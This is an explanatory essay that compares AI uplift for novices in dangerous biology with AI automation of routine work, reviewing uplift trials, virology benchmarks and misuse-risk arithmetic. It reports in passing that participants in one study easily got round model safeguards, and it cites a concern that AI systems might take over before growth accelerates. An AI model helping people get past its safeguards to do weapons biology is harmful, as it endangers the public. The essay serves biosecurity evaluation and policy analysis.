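# Which comes first: AI that helps novices with dangerous biology, or AI that automates routine work?

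## What is being compared, and when has a capability arrived?

Large language models are AI systems that write text and computer code in response to requests in ordinary language; ChatGPT is the best-known product. Developers, governments and outside researchers disagree about the order in which the larger effects of these systems will appear. A model might give someone without scientific training enough help to make a biological weapon. A model might also pay a company's invoices and settle its expense claims without a clerk's supervision. Economists long predicted that routine work would be automated first, but the developers of the most capable models wrote much of their safety policy around weapons.

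Two other abilities fall between these, so the comparison covers four: helping novices with biology, helping trained biologists, helping professionals in general, such as programmers or lawyers, with work they would have done anyway, and automating routine work. Different groups of researchers study each ability with different methods, which causes much of the difficulty in comparing them.

### Helping a person and doing the work

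*Uplift* is how much better people do a task with AI than with the other resources they have, usually the internet. If someone could fix a dripping tap in an hour with an online video or in forty minutes with a chatbot, the uplift is twenty minutes, however little she knew about taps beforehand. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in this sense, with internet-only resources as the baseline.

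*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects other meanings of "uplift": the UK AI Safety Institute used it with bad actors in mind, RAND (an American policy research institute) counts any gain in human performance, and OpenAI, which rarely used the word, meant the improvement of one model over another. Only RAND's meaning allows a comparison between biology and office work, but it still presumes a gain. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls "human uplift study" a misnomer because some of these studies find no improvement.

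A *novice* is a person with little or no training in the task, but studies differ on how much training is allowed. In the laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), novices had at most two weeks of relevant hands-on laboratory experience. Zhang and colleagues recruited people with little to no experience of complex biological experiments, including philosophy and English graduates. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), the less expert half of the participants were students who had taken at least one university biology course. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) also requires at least one relevant college course for biology, but excludes people who have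 finished a degree. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) A philosophy graduate who never took a biology course could therefore count as a novice in Zhang's study but not in the last two, so results about "novices" from different studies may not concern the same kind of people.

*Assistance* means that AI helps a person do work better or faster, while the person still does the work and is responsible for it. An example is a translator who corrects a machine draft and signs the result. *Automation* means that AI completes a task to an acceptable standard without a person doing any of it, as when a spam filter removes junk mail. *Routine work* recurs in similar form and follows rules that people can mostly write down. It may be office work, like checking expense claims against a travel policy, or manual work, like packing the same box repeatedly.

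Uplift depends on the user as well as the model. The same recipe chatbot may greatly improve the meals of a student who has never cooked and do nothing for a chef. Whether a model can automate a task also depends on the setting. A system may handle every invoice at a firm with tidy digital records but fail at one that keeps unsorted paper receipts.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, give a design that keeps these apart. They want every study to measure people alone (H), the AI alone (AI) and people with AI (HAI), and they define two ratios:

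- uplift, U = HAI / H
- synergy, S = HAI / max(H, AI)

A student working alone might score 20 out of 100 on a quiz, and 60 with a model that would have scored 80 by itself. U is 3, a large gain, but S is 0.75, so the pair did worse than the model would have done without her. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that models alone often beat the novices using them.

Neither ratio measures automation directly. Automation depends on the AI-alone score and on whether 80 is good enough, which the quiz can't show. Nobody can convert a threefold gain for amateurs in biology into a percentage of invoices paid, so the question of which is "further along" has no answer until someone defines what it means for each to have arrived.

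### Paper and laboratory

In biology, the gap between in silico tasks and wet lab work complicates the comparison. An *in silico task* is a biology task that a person or model does entirely on a computer or on paper, such as answering exam questions or comparing two genetic sequences. A *wet lab* is a laboratory where people handle living cells and other biological material, such as a hospital laboratory that grows bacteria from a throat swab. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that biological designs from AI are digital predictions, which harm nobody until someone physically produces them.

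*Tacit knowledge*, skill gained by practice that is hard to put into words, fills much of the gap. A baker knows by touch when dough is ready but would struggle to describe the feeling. A language model works mostly in words, so one would expect it to help less here. It can also mislead. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a small exercise in which volunteers with AI received false details about the laboratory equipment and became substantially confused. An experienced technician might have caught the error immediately. Office work also involves tacit knowledge, such as knowing which supplier always sends the wrong total, but its materials are more often already on a screen.

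### Four stages of arrival

People announce that a capability "is here" on very different grounds. It helps to separate four.

The earliest point at which a capability could be said to have arrived is when a model scores highly on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that developers use to compare models. A good result is like passing the written part of a driving test. Benchmarks are cheap to run and repeatable, but they involve no users, so *Principles and Guidelines* states that a model's high score does not imply that people who use it will perform better on real tasks. Paskov and colleagues also judge that benchmarks alone poorly predict downstream effects, especially for economically or strategically important work.

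The next stage is when people perform better with AI in a controlled study. The strongest kind of study is a *randomised controlled trial*, which assigns people by chance to groups with and without AI and compares their results. For example, a teacher could toss a coin for each pupil to decide who gets a revision app, then mark all the exams the same way. Chance makes the groups similar apart from the app, so a difference in marks too large to be luck is evidence that the app caused it.

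A model can pass the first stage and miss the second. Gupta and colleagues, working on Amazon's models, compared people with and without AI on paper exercises in all four weapons domains. Expert graders, who did not know which group had produced the work, sometimes rated the work done with AI as equivalent to expert instruction. But the study confirmed a material gain over public tools only in the radiological domain and did not confirm one in biology. Someone who looked only at the quality of the instructions would have concluded that the capability had arrived.

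The next stage is *end-to-end success*, which means completing every necessary step of a task. Long tasks can fail often even when each step usually succeeds. If a job has ten steps and somebody has an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, the whole job succeeds only about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). A claim at this stage has to include a success rate, because succeeding half the time and succeeding 99 times in 100 are different capabilities. Hong and colleagues caution that even their long trial tested separate tasks, not one continuous project.

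For work that models do alone, researchers often express this kind of success as a *time horizon*, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If a bookkeeper needs two hours to reconcile a month's accounts, and a model succeeds on half of the tasks of that length, its 50% time horizon is two hours. Its 80% horizon will be shorter. These figures usually come from test tasks, so a long horizon doesn't show that the model would perform as well in a particular firm.

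The last stage is measurable effects in the world. For routine work, these might be fewer clerks per invoice or a fall in job advertisements. For dangerous biology, the effect would be an attack or a foiled plot. No real attack with AI help had happened when the news outlet Transformer published *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, but that is limited evidence that the capability hasn't arrived, because it could exist for years without any such effect. As Transformer points out, the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet bioattacks remain extremely rare because people with the skill seldom have the motive.

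Two hypothetical AI capabilities show how the order can flip: helping people tune a piano for the first time, and settling expense claims automatically.

| Stage | Help for first-time piano tuners | Automatic settlement of expense claims |
|---|---|---|
| High test score | Year 1: the model outscores professional tuners on a written exam | Year 2: the model outscores clerks on sample claims |
| Gain in a controlled human study | Year 4: beginners with the model tune better than beginners with videos | Year 3: clerks with the model work faster than clerks without it |
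| End-to-end success at a stated rate | Year 6: half of beginners tune a whole piano acceptably | Year 5: the model settles 99 claims in 100 correctly, with no clerk |
| Effects in the world | Year 7: professional tuners lose bookings | Year 9: firms employ fewer clerks |

Piano tuning leads on the exam. Expense claims lead in the human study and in end-to-end success, because tuning a piano, unlike filing a claim, takes a trained ear. Tuning leads again in adoption, because its users are individuals who don't need anyone's permission, while firms have to satisfy auditors and work with old software. Two people could therefore cite this table accurately and still disagree about which capability came first, because they are using different measures.

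*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that human studies in this field should richly describe how AI changes what people do, rather than run formal hypothesis tests. This argument has some merit, since a single verdict can hide why people failed. But a developer with a release date has to make a yes-or-no decision, and description alone does not establish which results should count as a yes.

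### Relative and absolute gains

A threefold relative uplift can still leave almost everyone failing. If 1% of people complete a difficult task with the internet and 3% complete it with a model, the absolute gain is two percentage points, and 97% of people using the model still fail. A rise from 40% to 80% is only a twofold uplift, but it changes the task from one that most people fail to one that most people complete.

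Ratios are also unstable when successes are rare. With 100 people in each group, three successes in the AI group and one in the internet group give a ratio of 3. One more success in the internet group would lower the ratio to 1.5, and one fewer would make the denominator zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat a zero denominator as infinite uplift and want it to trigger the highest level of scrutiny, reasoning that AI has made possible what was impossible before. That is sensible if the true baseline is zero, but a small study can record no successes even when it isn't. If the true success rate is 1%, a group of 70 people has about an even chance of having no successes.

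Gupta and colleagues avoid some of this by using separate criteria for the gain over public tools and for how reliably the help leads to success across users. Both are necessary because help for novices can become a serious danger at a success rate far too low for automation to be useful. No employer would use a system that gets 3% of payroll right, but a 3% chance of success for each person who attempts a mass killing would be intolerable.

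The baseline also changes over time. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies, and report that AI tools are now so common in ordinary work that a fair comparison group is hard to define. If everyday web search comes to include AI answers, measured uplift over "the internet" could fall even as the public becomes more capable in absolute terms.

### Why the order matters

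The order in which these capabilities arrive determines which safeguards must be ready first. If AI can help novices with dangerous biology before it broadly automates routine work, limits on model access and defences against disease must be in place before AI has visibly changed the economy. If automation comes first, governments must first adapt employment policy, and they get some visible warning that AI systems have become capable.

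Developers try to handle this with *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. Evaluation results also have legal weight. Paskov and colleagues point to the European Union's AI Act, which mandates evaluations of the most advanced models, and to state laws in California and New York on public reporting of safety evaluations. But capability thresholds are often loosely worded. *Principles and Guidelines* criticizes many of them for referring to increasing human abilities or automating expert work without specifying whether the human in the comparison already has AI.

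People disagree about whose uplift should trigger a warning. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, argues that models will give experts useful help well before novices, so a threshold tied to novices would trigger late. A commenter replied with a rough estimate that if one person in a million wants to kill millions, there are about 300 such people among 300 million Americans, but 0.2 among 200,000 biology PhDs. The author accepted the numbers but stood by the point about timing. The two positions are compatible, because expert gains may be the better early signal even if novices are the larger eventual danger.

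Planners who can't wait for the evidence use forecasts. Some of these come from *superforecasters*, generalists with a proven record of accuracy, such as a retired teacher who has given good probabilities for hundreds of questions about elections and oil prices.

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues against using economic growth to judge when AI has become dangerous, a view he calls a strong opinion, lightly held. He worried that AI systems might take over before growth accelerates, and he objected to the habit of defining transformative AI by a tenfold acceleration in growth. His argument applies fairly well to biology. Growth figures reflect a capability only after thousands of firms have adopted it, whereas misuse needs one small group with access to a model. Unchanged growth would therefore be reassuring only if there were independent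 grounds to expect automation first.

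## Why would one capability arrive before another?

Long before language models existed, economists had reason to expect the automation of routine work to come first. They reasoned that a computer can do a job once somebody has written down how to do it, and that routine work is the easiest kind to write down. The newer view, that dangerous help for novices might come first, is based on what language models learn in training and how few successes someone misusing a model needs.

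### The routine-first prediction

*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) traces programmable machines back to the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns by following holes punched in cards. Computing later became far cheaper, but computers still needed instructions for every contingency. The paper therefore calls a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit rules, and nonroutine if nobody understands the rules well enough to program them. Its nonroutine examples include driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a personal cheque, which most adults can do without being able to explain how.

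They put this into a small model of the economy:

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

Q is output, R is routine labour, C is computers, N is nonroutine labour, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of nonroutine work. R and C are added together, so a unit of computing can replace a unit of routine labour, and no employer will pay more for the labour than for the computing. N multiplies that sum, so cheaper computing makes nonroutine workers more productive. As the price of computers falls, firms replace routine workers and want more nonroutine workers.

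American data from 1960 to 1998 fitted the model. Routine office and manual work began to decline in the 1970s, while work that involved analysis or dealing with people grew. The shift was largest in the industries that adopted computers fastest. It was small in the 1960s, before computers spread.

Frey and Osborne (2013) argued in *The Future of Employment* that automating a task no longer required written rules. A machine-learning program finds patterns in examples, so developers need enough examples and a clear measure of success. For instance, Google could score its machine translations against United Nations documents that human experts had translated into six languages. Engineers were also making progress on driving and reading handwriting, the two tasks that Autor and colleagues had considered beyond computers ten years earlier.

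Frey and Osborne named three bottlenecks that would protect some jobs from automation: handling irregular objects in cluttered places, creativity, and social intelligence. They estimated a probability of automation for each of 702 occupations and put about 47% of American employment at high risk, meaning a probability above 0.7 of becoming automatable, perhaps within a decade or two. This group included most office support, transport and factory jobs, and low-paid jobs were generally more at risk than well-paid ones. Dishwashers looked easier to automate than public relations specialists, and mathematicians looked fairly safe because their work is creative. Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs could technically be automated and did not try to estimate how many would actually be lost.

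The case that AI will automate routine work first has three premises. Routine work is predictable, so a system rarely faces unfamiliar situations. It is repetitive, so it provides many examples to learn from. Its results are also easy to check, so developers can tell whether a system is improving.

The premise about checking has held up best. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls verifiability the most predictive feature of what AI can learn to do well (quoted in Willison, 2025). A system can practise a task if it can start over after each attempt, try many times, and get an automatic score each time. Checking expense claims against a travel policy meets these conditions, but so do writing software that must pass a set of tests and proving a theorem that another program can verify, neither of which is routine. Tasks that are easy to check are often not simple, though the older argument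 assumed they were.

### Language models and expert desk work

The premise about data has held up less well. Language models learn from books, articles and websites, and people publish far more about tax law or algebra than about how a particular firm files its receipts. So the work best documented in a model's training data is often work that takes a person years to learn.

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, estimated which jobs language models could affect. Human raters and an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 judged tasks from a database of 1,016 American occupations. They counted a task as *exposed* if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time a person needs to do it without lowering the quality. The narrowest of the three measures includes only tasks for which a plain chatbot would be enough. The widest also includes tasks that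 would need extra software, at full weight, and the main measure gives those tasks half weight.

On the main measure, the human raters put average exposure at 6% in jobs that need little or no preparation, such as dishwashing, 47% in jobs that usually need a bachelor's degree, and 43% in jobs that need a master's degree or more. Public relations specialists scored 81%, and mathematicians scored 100% on the widest measure. The two studies measured different things, but this one reversed the contrast between dishwashers and public relations specialists in *The Future of Employment*.

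Some routine work was still highly exposed to language models. Tax preparers, for example, also scored 100% on the widest measure. When Eloundou and colleagues compared their results with earlier ones, they found that exposure rose with the amount of routine cognitive work in a job and fell with the amount of routine manual work. After they controlled for the other measures, exposure also fell slightly as the 2013 automation scores rose. Routine desk work therefore remained among the work expected to be automated early, now alongside a lot of expert work, while routine manual work was expected to follow later.

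Exposure is weaker evidence about automation than about assistance. It measures time saved, and the study does not distinguish between tools that help workers and tools that replace them. A mathematician whose job is 100% exposed might still do all of her own mathematics, only faster. The ratings are also judgements by people who knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations. Some results look odd, such as fairly high exposure for barbers.

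Someone who predicts that routine work will be automated first can therefore keep most of that prediction. AI may assist with expert work first but still automate routine office work first, because a system that works alone has to handle every unusual case, and routine work has fewer of them. This argument seems good for office work but is much weaker for manual work.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but that it was very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. The idea that tasks people find hard may be easy for a machine, and the reverse, is called *Moravec's paradox*. It fits the difference between the two kinds of routine work. People write down how to do algebra because they have to learn it deliberately, but hardly anyone writes down how to pick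 a sock out of a pile of laundry.

In *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, Frey and Osborne revisited their automation forecast from a decade earlier. They had rated journalists, scientists, software engineers and architects as low-risk, and now asked whether they had underestimated the near-term scope of automation. They changed their view of manual work very little. One reason, Osborne said in the University of Oxford's *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets*, is that "we can't accept mistakes" in the physical world, and the new models make many. A robot that drops a tray of glasses can't simply try again, as a chatbot can after a wrong answer.

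Frey and Osborne themselves give a good reason not to expect all manual work to be automated late. Engineers have usually automated manual jobs by changing the job or the workplace until the difficult skill was no longer necessary. They automated lamplighting, for example, without building a robot that could carry a ladder and climb lampposts. Amazon guides its warehouse robots with stickers on the floor, and builders move construction into factories, where conditions vary less. Autor and colleagues had already borrowed the same point from the economist Herbert Simon, writing in a footnote that a controlled environment can substitute for flexibility.

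Manual work is too broad a category to be automated all at once. Machines were fitting windscreens on assembly lines long before chatbots existed, because every car arrives in the same position. Most of the remaining manual work is in places that nobody has rebuilt for machines, such as homes, small shops and building sites, and rebuilding them takes money and time even after the technology works. A purpose-built warehouse could automate repetitive box packing many years before a florist does.

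### The case for novice biology first

This argument also has three premises. The first, which resembles the one about expert desk work, is that models absorb written expertise early, and biology has an enormous written literature. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness, told Transformer that typing a question and getting a synthesised answer is starkly different from hunting for the pieces yourself and probably failing. Novices gain most from synthesised answers because they don't know which pieces to look for.

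In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera accepts that models help with research and planning, but argues that most of the remaining work is physical and depends on tacit knowledge. On this view, the first premise is true of paper exercises but gives little information about laboratory work.

The second premise is that a misuser needs only one success, whereas a firm needs reliability. If capability grows gradually from zero, models will succeed occasionally before they succeed reliably, so misuse could become possible while the same models are far too unreliable for payroll. This is probably the best argument for expecting biology first, but it assumes that the two tasks are about equally difficult. If the biology is much harder, even one success may come later than reliable payroll work. Each failed attempt also takes an attacker time and money, and brings a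 risk of injury or discovery.

The third premise is that many people may try. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, worries that a potentially large number of malicious but otherwise average people will have access to AI, and that "sooner or later one of them will do it", as Transformer quotes him. The standard reply is that many biologists already have the skill, yet they rarely carry out attacks. That shows the motive is uncommon among biologists, but not how common it would be in a much larger population. Amodei's prediction also applies only to people who have an easy way to kill millions, and whether AI makes it easy is the point in dispute.

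Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tried to put numbers on the third premise. He breaks the risk of an epidemic started by a lone attacker into six factors:

- how many people there are of a given type, such as biology PhDs or science graduates
- what share of them could do the laboratory work
- what share the authorities or other obstacles would stop
- what share would try in a given year
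- how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic
- how many people would die if it did

He then imagines future AI systems that help with planning and enable an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to do the laboratory work. Without further safeguards, he estimates that the number of people who could carry out the work would rise from 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1%. His 90% ranges for that yearly chance are wide, at 0.02% to 1.4% without these systems and 0.15% to about 13% with them.

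In these estimates, the number of capable people grows elevenfold but the risk grows only sevenfold, partly because Righetti assumes the newly capable are less likely to try. He puts the yearly rate of attempts at about 0.3 per million for biology PhDs and 0.06 per million for science graduates with AI. There are far too few cases to check either figure, and the result depends heavily on both. His model is most useful for showing where people disagree. For example, someone who thinks graduates are as likely to try as PhDs will get a much higher risk from the same evidence about AI.

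### Seven steps, twenty attempts

All of this leaves open how much AI changes one person's chance of success. Olvera works out that chance by multiplying the chances at the separate steps:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇

If each of seven steps has a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all seven is 0.5 to the seventh power, or 0.8%. She concludes that the overall odds will remain extremely low even if a model helps with some steps.

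Suppose a model raises two of the seven steps to 90% and does nothing for the other five. P becomes 0.9² × 0.5⁵, or 2.5%. The uplift is a little over threefold, and a person with the model still fails about 39 times in 40. Olvera is right about the single attempt. To reach even odds of finishing, all seven steps would have to rise to about 91%. (The same help would take someone who already manages the other five steps at 90% from 15% to 48%, which is one reason to expect experts to gain first.)

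A negligible chance of success for one person can become a serious possibility for a group, even though nearly every member of the group fails. If n attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability P, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. Over 20 attempts, that is about 15% without the model and 40% with it.

But the formula's 40% assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose success requires a manual skill that only one novice in ten has. With the model's help, novices who have the skill succeed in a quarter of their attempts, and the rest never succeed. The average success rate is still 2.5% per attempt. Now suppose one novice, picked at random, makes all 20 attempts. She will almost certainly succeed at least once if she has the skill, but the chance that she has it is only one in ten, so her overall chance of success is about 10%.

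| Situation | Chance in one attempt | Chance of at least one success in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven steps at 50%, independent attempts | 0.8% | 15% |
| Two steps raised to 90%, independent attempts | 2.5% | 40% |
| Same average, but one person makes every attempt and only one in ten has the skill | 2.5% | 10% |

There would still be a 40% chance that at least one of twenty different novices succeeds, if their skills are unrelated. The third premise therefore depends on having many people, because repeated attempts by the same few are a poor substitute. Even separate people can fail together if they share a source of error. If they all get the same wrong answer from the same model, twenty attempts may be little more likely to succeed than one.

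The steps within an attempt may not be independent either, because a careful person tends to be careful throughout. Multiplying the average success rates for each step can then underestimate how many novices finish. If half of all novices had an 80% chance at every step and the other half had 20%, the average for each step would still be 50%. But about 10% of novices would finish the whole project, some thirteen times the 0.8% that simple multiplication gives, and nearly all of them would come from the group with an 80% chance. Being able to repeat a failed step would also raise the figure, though less if the mistake only shows several steps later, which Olvera describes as a common problem in biology.

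A single very hard step has the opposite effect. If one step works 1% of the time, then even with perfect help on the other six, the whole project will succeed at most 1% of the time. An average score across steps would hide this. Two models could have the same average, but one could be much more dangerous because it helps with the step where people get stuck.

### The same arithmetic for a firm

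Success rates also multiply across steps when a firm automates its invoices, but here the rates are high to begin with. If the process has ten steps and the system gets each one right 99% of the time, all ten go right in about 90% of cases. A firm with 10,000 invoices a month would have to find and fix nearly a thousand of them. To cut failures to one invoice in a hundred, the system would have to get each step right 99.9% of the time.

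Repetition helps a misuser, who may need only one success, but hurts a firm because each additional task is another chance for error. With 20 invoices, the chance that at least one goes wrong is about 87%. A model can therefore do very well in a demonstration and still need a clerk to check its work.

The calculation leaves out ways firms can get round this. Clerks also make mistakes, so the system may only need to match them. A firm can also have software compare each invoice with the purchase order and send the doubtful ones to a person. If the system can identify the doubtful tenth of invoices, the other nine-tenths may need no human involvement, and the firm can automate most of the work with a system too unreliable to handle all of it. This works because invoices are easy to check and most mistakes can be corrected the following week. Where one error can injure somebody or lead to the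 loss of a licence, the firm will need the higher reliability from the start.

The one-success argument is therefore sound about thresholds, but it doesn't establish which capability will come first. A novice in the example starts at 0.8% on a long task that involves skilled manual work, while the invoice system starts on a task that suits it, with the documents already on a screen.

Tacit knowledge is the main reason the starting points differ, and it slows manual automation for the same reason it slows novices in the laboratory. Little of it appears in a model's training text, and it fits poorly with Karpathy's conditions for practice, because physical attempts are slow, use up materials, and often need an experienced person to judge the result. Neither a robot in a kitchen nor a beginner in a laboratory can learn it from a better explanation alone.

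Firms have more ways to work around AI's limits than a novice working in secret does. A firm can reorganize the work to suit the AI, or keep a person for the difficult tasks. A beginner in an ordinary laboratory has colleagues who notice when something looks wrong, but as Olvera points out, a person working in secret has to troubleshoot without them. Routine office work mostly avoids this problem. Rare errors hold back its automation instead.

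## How much does AI help novices with biology on paper?

The earliest controlled studies found no clear gain for people who planned with a chatbot. A few years later, novices with AI answered several times as many biology questions correctly as novices with only the internet, and they outscored trained biologists on some tests. Better models probably explain much of the change, but the tasks changed too. Participants in the early studies had to research or write a plan, whereas most of the later evidence comes from questions with an answer key.

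### The early studies

In 2023, Soice and colleagues had three small groups of students with no scientific training use chatbots, and concluded that AI would make dangerous biology widely accessible. The study had no comparison group. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that it therefore did not measure how much the students could have found with a search engine.

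*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a RAND study, compared attack plans written with and without a language model. Twelve teams of three people played attackers in four invented scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams also had a language model from the summer of 2023. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a plan.

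Eight specialists, half in biology and half in security, scored the plans from 1 to 9. Because an attack needs both the biology and the security parts to work, Mouton and colleagues multiplied the two scores and took the square root. A plan with 9 for one and 1 for the other got 3, instead of the 5 that a simple average would give.

Teams with a model scored 3.30 on average, and teams without one scored 3.52. If the models made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this big about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). None of the plans was good enough to carry out, and Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond what the models could help with.

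The study was too small to support much confidence in that conclusion. The internet group had only four teams, and the published figures are compatible with anything from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. One of the two models also refused many detailed questions, which sent its users back to search engines, so its result reflects its safeguards as well as its knowledge.

This also wasn't really a test of novices, because RAND wanted each of the twelve teams to include someone with biology experience. Two extra teams that had a model but knew little about biology or language models came last and third from last of the fifteen teams. A third extra team, which knew language models well but not biology, got the highest score. However, fewer specialists scored its plan, and they skipped a discussion stage that had lowered the other teams' scores. Mouton and colleagues credit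 that team's biology score mainly to careful reading of published papers, and think that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a model.

Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought that neither this study nor OpenAI's, published around the same time, was conclusive. With more participants, the same differences in score could have been statistically significant. OpenAI's would have been significant even without more participants if it hadn't applied a correction that critics disputed. He also objected that both studies tested only whether people could find information or write a plan, not whether they could make anything.

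Peppin and colleagues reviewed four early studies and found little support for popular fears about the models of the time. All three studies that compared AI with the internet had used the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific. Peppin and colleagues argued that finding information is usually an early step in a long process, and they knew of no experiment on how better information changes the chance of success at later steps. They wanted researchers to study the whole process, including materials, skills and facilities.

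Their point about the chain is still good, but their reassurance about the models is weaker because it rests on small studies that could easily have missed a real gain. RAND itself published a very different view in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which argued from examples that models could already guide motivated users. Examples can show what a model is able to explain, but they can't establish uplift without a comparison.

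### The Virology Capabilities Test

Many biology tests soon became too easy to distinguish between good models. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes most published multiple-choice tests in this area as saturated, meaning that models score close to the maximum. One exception was the *Virology Capabilities Test*, which SecureBio developed with other researchers. It has 322 questions about practical laboratory work with viruses.

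A question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that tracks scores on such tests, the questions cover knowledge that matters for competent lab work and is hard to find by searching the web. A baking version might show a photo of a collapsed loaf, describe how the baker made it, and list five statements about the cause. The person taking the test has to pick all the true statements and none of the false ones to get any credit. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the five statements would get about 3% of questions right.

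The experts were virologists answering questions in their own specialties. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. On average they got 22.1% right. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model got 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on the questions each expert had answered.

*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 and found that the top score on the questions without images more than quadrupled. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It scored 52.0%, the highest result SecureBio had recorded, and was the second model to beat every expert who had taken the test, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

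The experts' average of 22% is low mostly because of the marking, which gives credit only for judging all five statements in a question correctly. Someone who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time will get all five right only 22% of the time (0.74 to the fifth power), if her mistakes are independent. At 85% per statement she would get 44% of the questions right, so o3 could double the experts' score by being moderately better at judging each statement. The experts also worked without help, whereas a virologist with a failed experiment can usually ask a colleague.

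### Novices with and without models

A model's own score doesn't show what a novice could do with it. Zhang and colleagues tested novices on eight sets of tasks, including the virology test. Six sets had short-answer or multiple-choice questions, and two involved longer work, mostly programming. People had up to an hour and a half for most of the questions and up to 13 hours for the longest task. In the AI condition, they could compare answers from several models, including o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

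Ten people, most of them from fields such as English, film and psychology, answered the short questions over two months. They switched between using models and using only the internet from one task to the next, so each person's results with models could be compared with their own results without them. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds did the longer work. Most did one task each, and they were randomly assigned to work with or without AI.

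In a study by Zhang and colleagues, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, or roughly three and a half times. That is a large gain, but novices with models still got more than four in five answers wrong. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers for each wrong one.

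The novices did better with models on seven of the eight sets. On a test about human pathogens, their score rose from 10.4% to 41.3%. On one programming task it rose from 16.7% to 77.8%, but on another everyone in both groups scored zero.

Four question sets had scores from experts working without AI, and novices with models beat the experts on three of them. The novices scored 27.7% against the experts' 22.2% on the virology test and 41.3% against 31.0% on human pathogens, but 25.3% against 32.5% on general molecular biology. The comparison favors the novices, because they had up to 90 minutes for a question and the experts had at most 30. It still shows that people with almost no biology background could match specialists on a written test when they had a chatbot and enough time.

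The groups' virology scores are easier to interpret when converted, as above, into accuracy on single statements. The novices and experts answered only some of the questions, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Who answered | Whole questions right | Equivalent accuracy per statement, with five statements |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tossing a coin | 3% | 50% |
| Novices with the internet | 5% | 55% |
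| Experts without AI | 22% | 74% |
| Novices with models | 28% | 77% |
| o3 alone, April 2025 | 44% | 85% |
| GPT-5.5 alone, before release, April 2026 | 52% | 88% |

Novices with only the internet did barely better than guessing, partly because the questions are designed to be hard to answer with a web search. With a baseline that low, even a modest gain from AI looks large when expressed as a ratio. The gain might be much smaller on tasks that a good search can solve, but the questions a search can't answer may be the ones where a beginner would otherwise get stuck.

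The one set with no gain supports the idea that a lot depends on search. In a long virology design exercise, people with models scored 53.4% and people without them 58.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. Everyone had received the key scientific paper beforehand. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of the advantage, because nobody had to find the right source. (They also left part of the instructions out by mistake and some models refused to help, so the result isn't clean.)

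Other features of the study make the size of the effect uncertain. The results on short questions depend on ten people, however many questions each answered. Some participants had experience testing models or writing prompts and may have used AI better than most novices would. Participants also knew whether they had AI, so those without it might have given up sooner on questions they thought only a chatbot could answer. Still, these problems alone can't easily explain such a large gain on most of the sets.

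Zhang and colleagues also say that the models' safeguards did little to stop participants, because 89.6% of those with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting round them. They used language models to look for such signs in participants' written notes. The safeguards may well have been weak, but this is a poor way to measure it, because the same method found signs of a model refusing to help in the notes of 22% of people in the internet condition, who were not supposed to have a model.

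### Why models alone often did better

Novices using models scored lower than the best model working alone. On the molecular biology questions, the model scored 49.2%, nearly twice as much as the novices. On LAB-Bench, a broader set of laboratory questions, the model scored 60.5% and the novices scored 42.2%.

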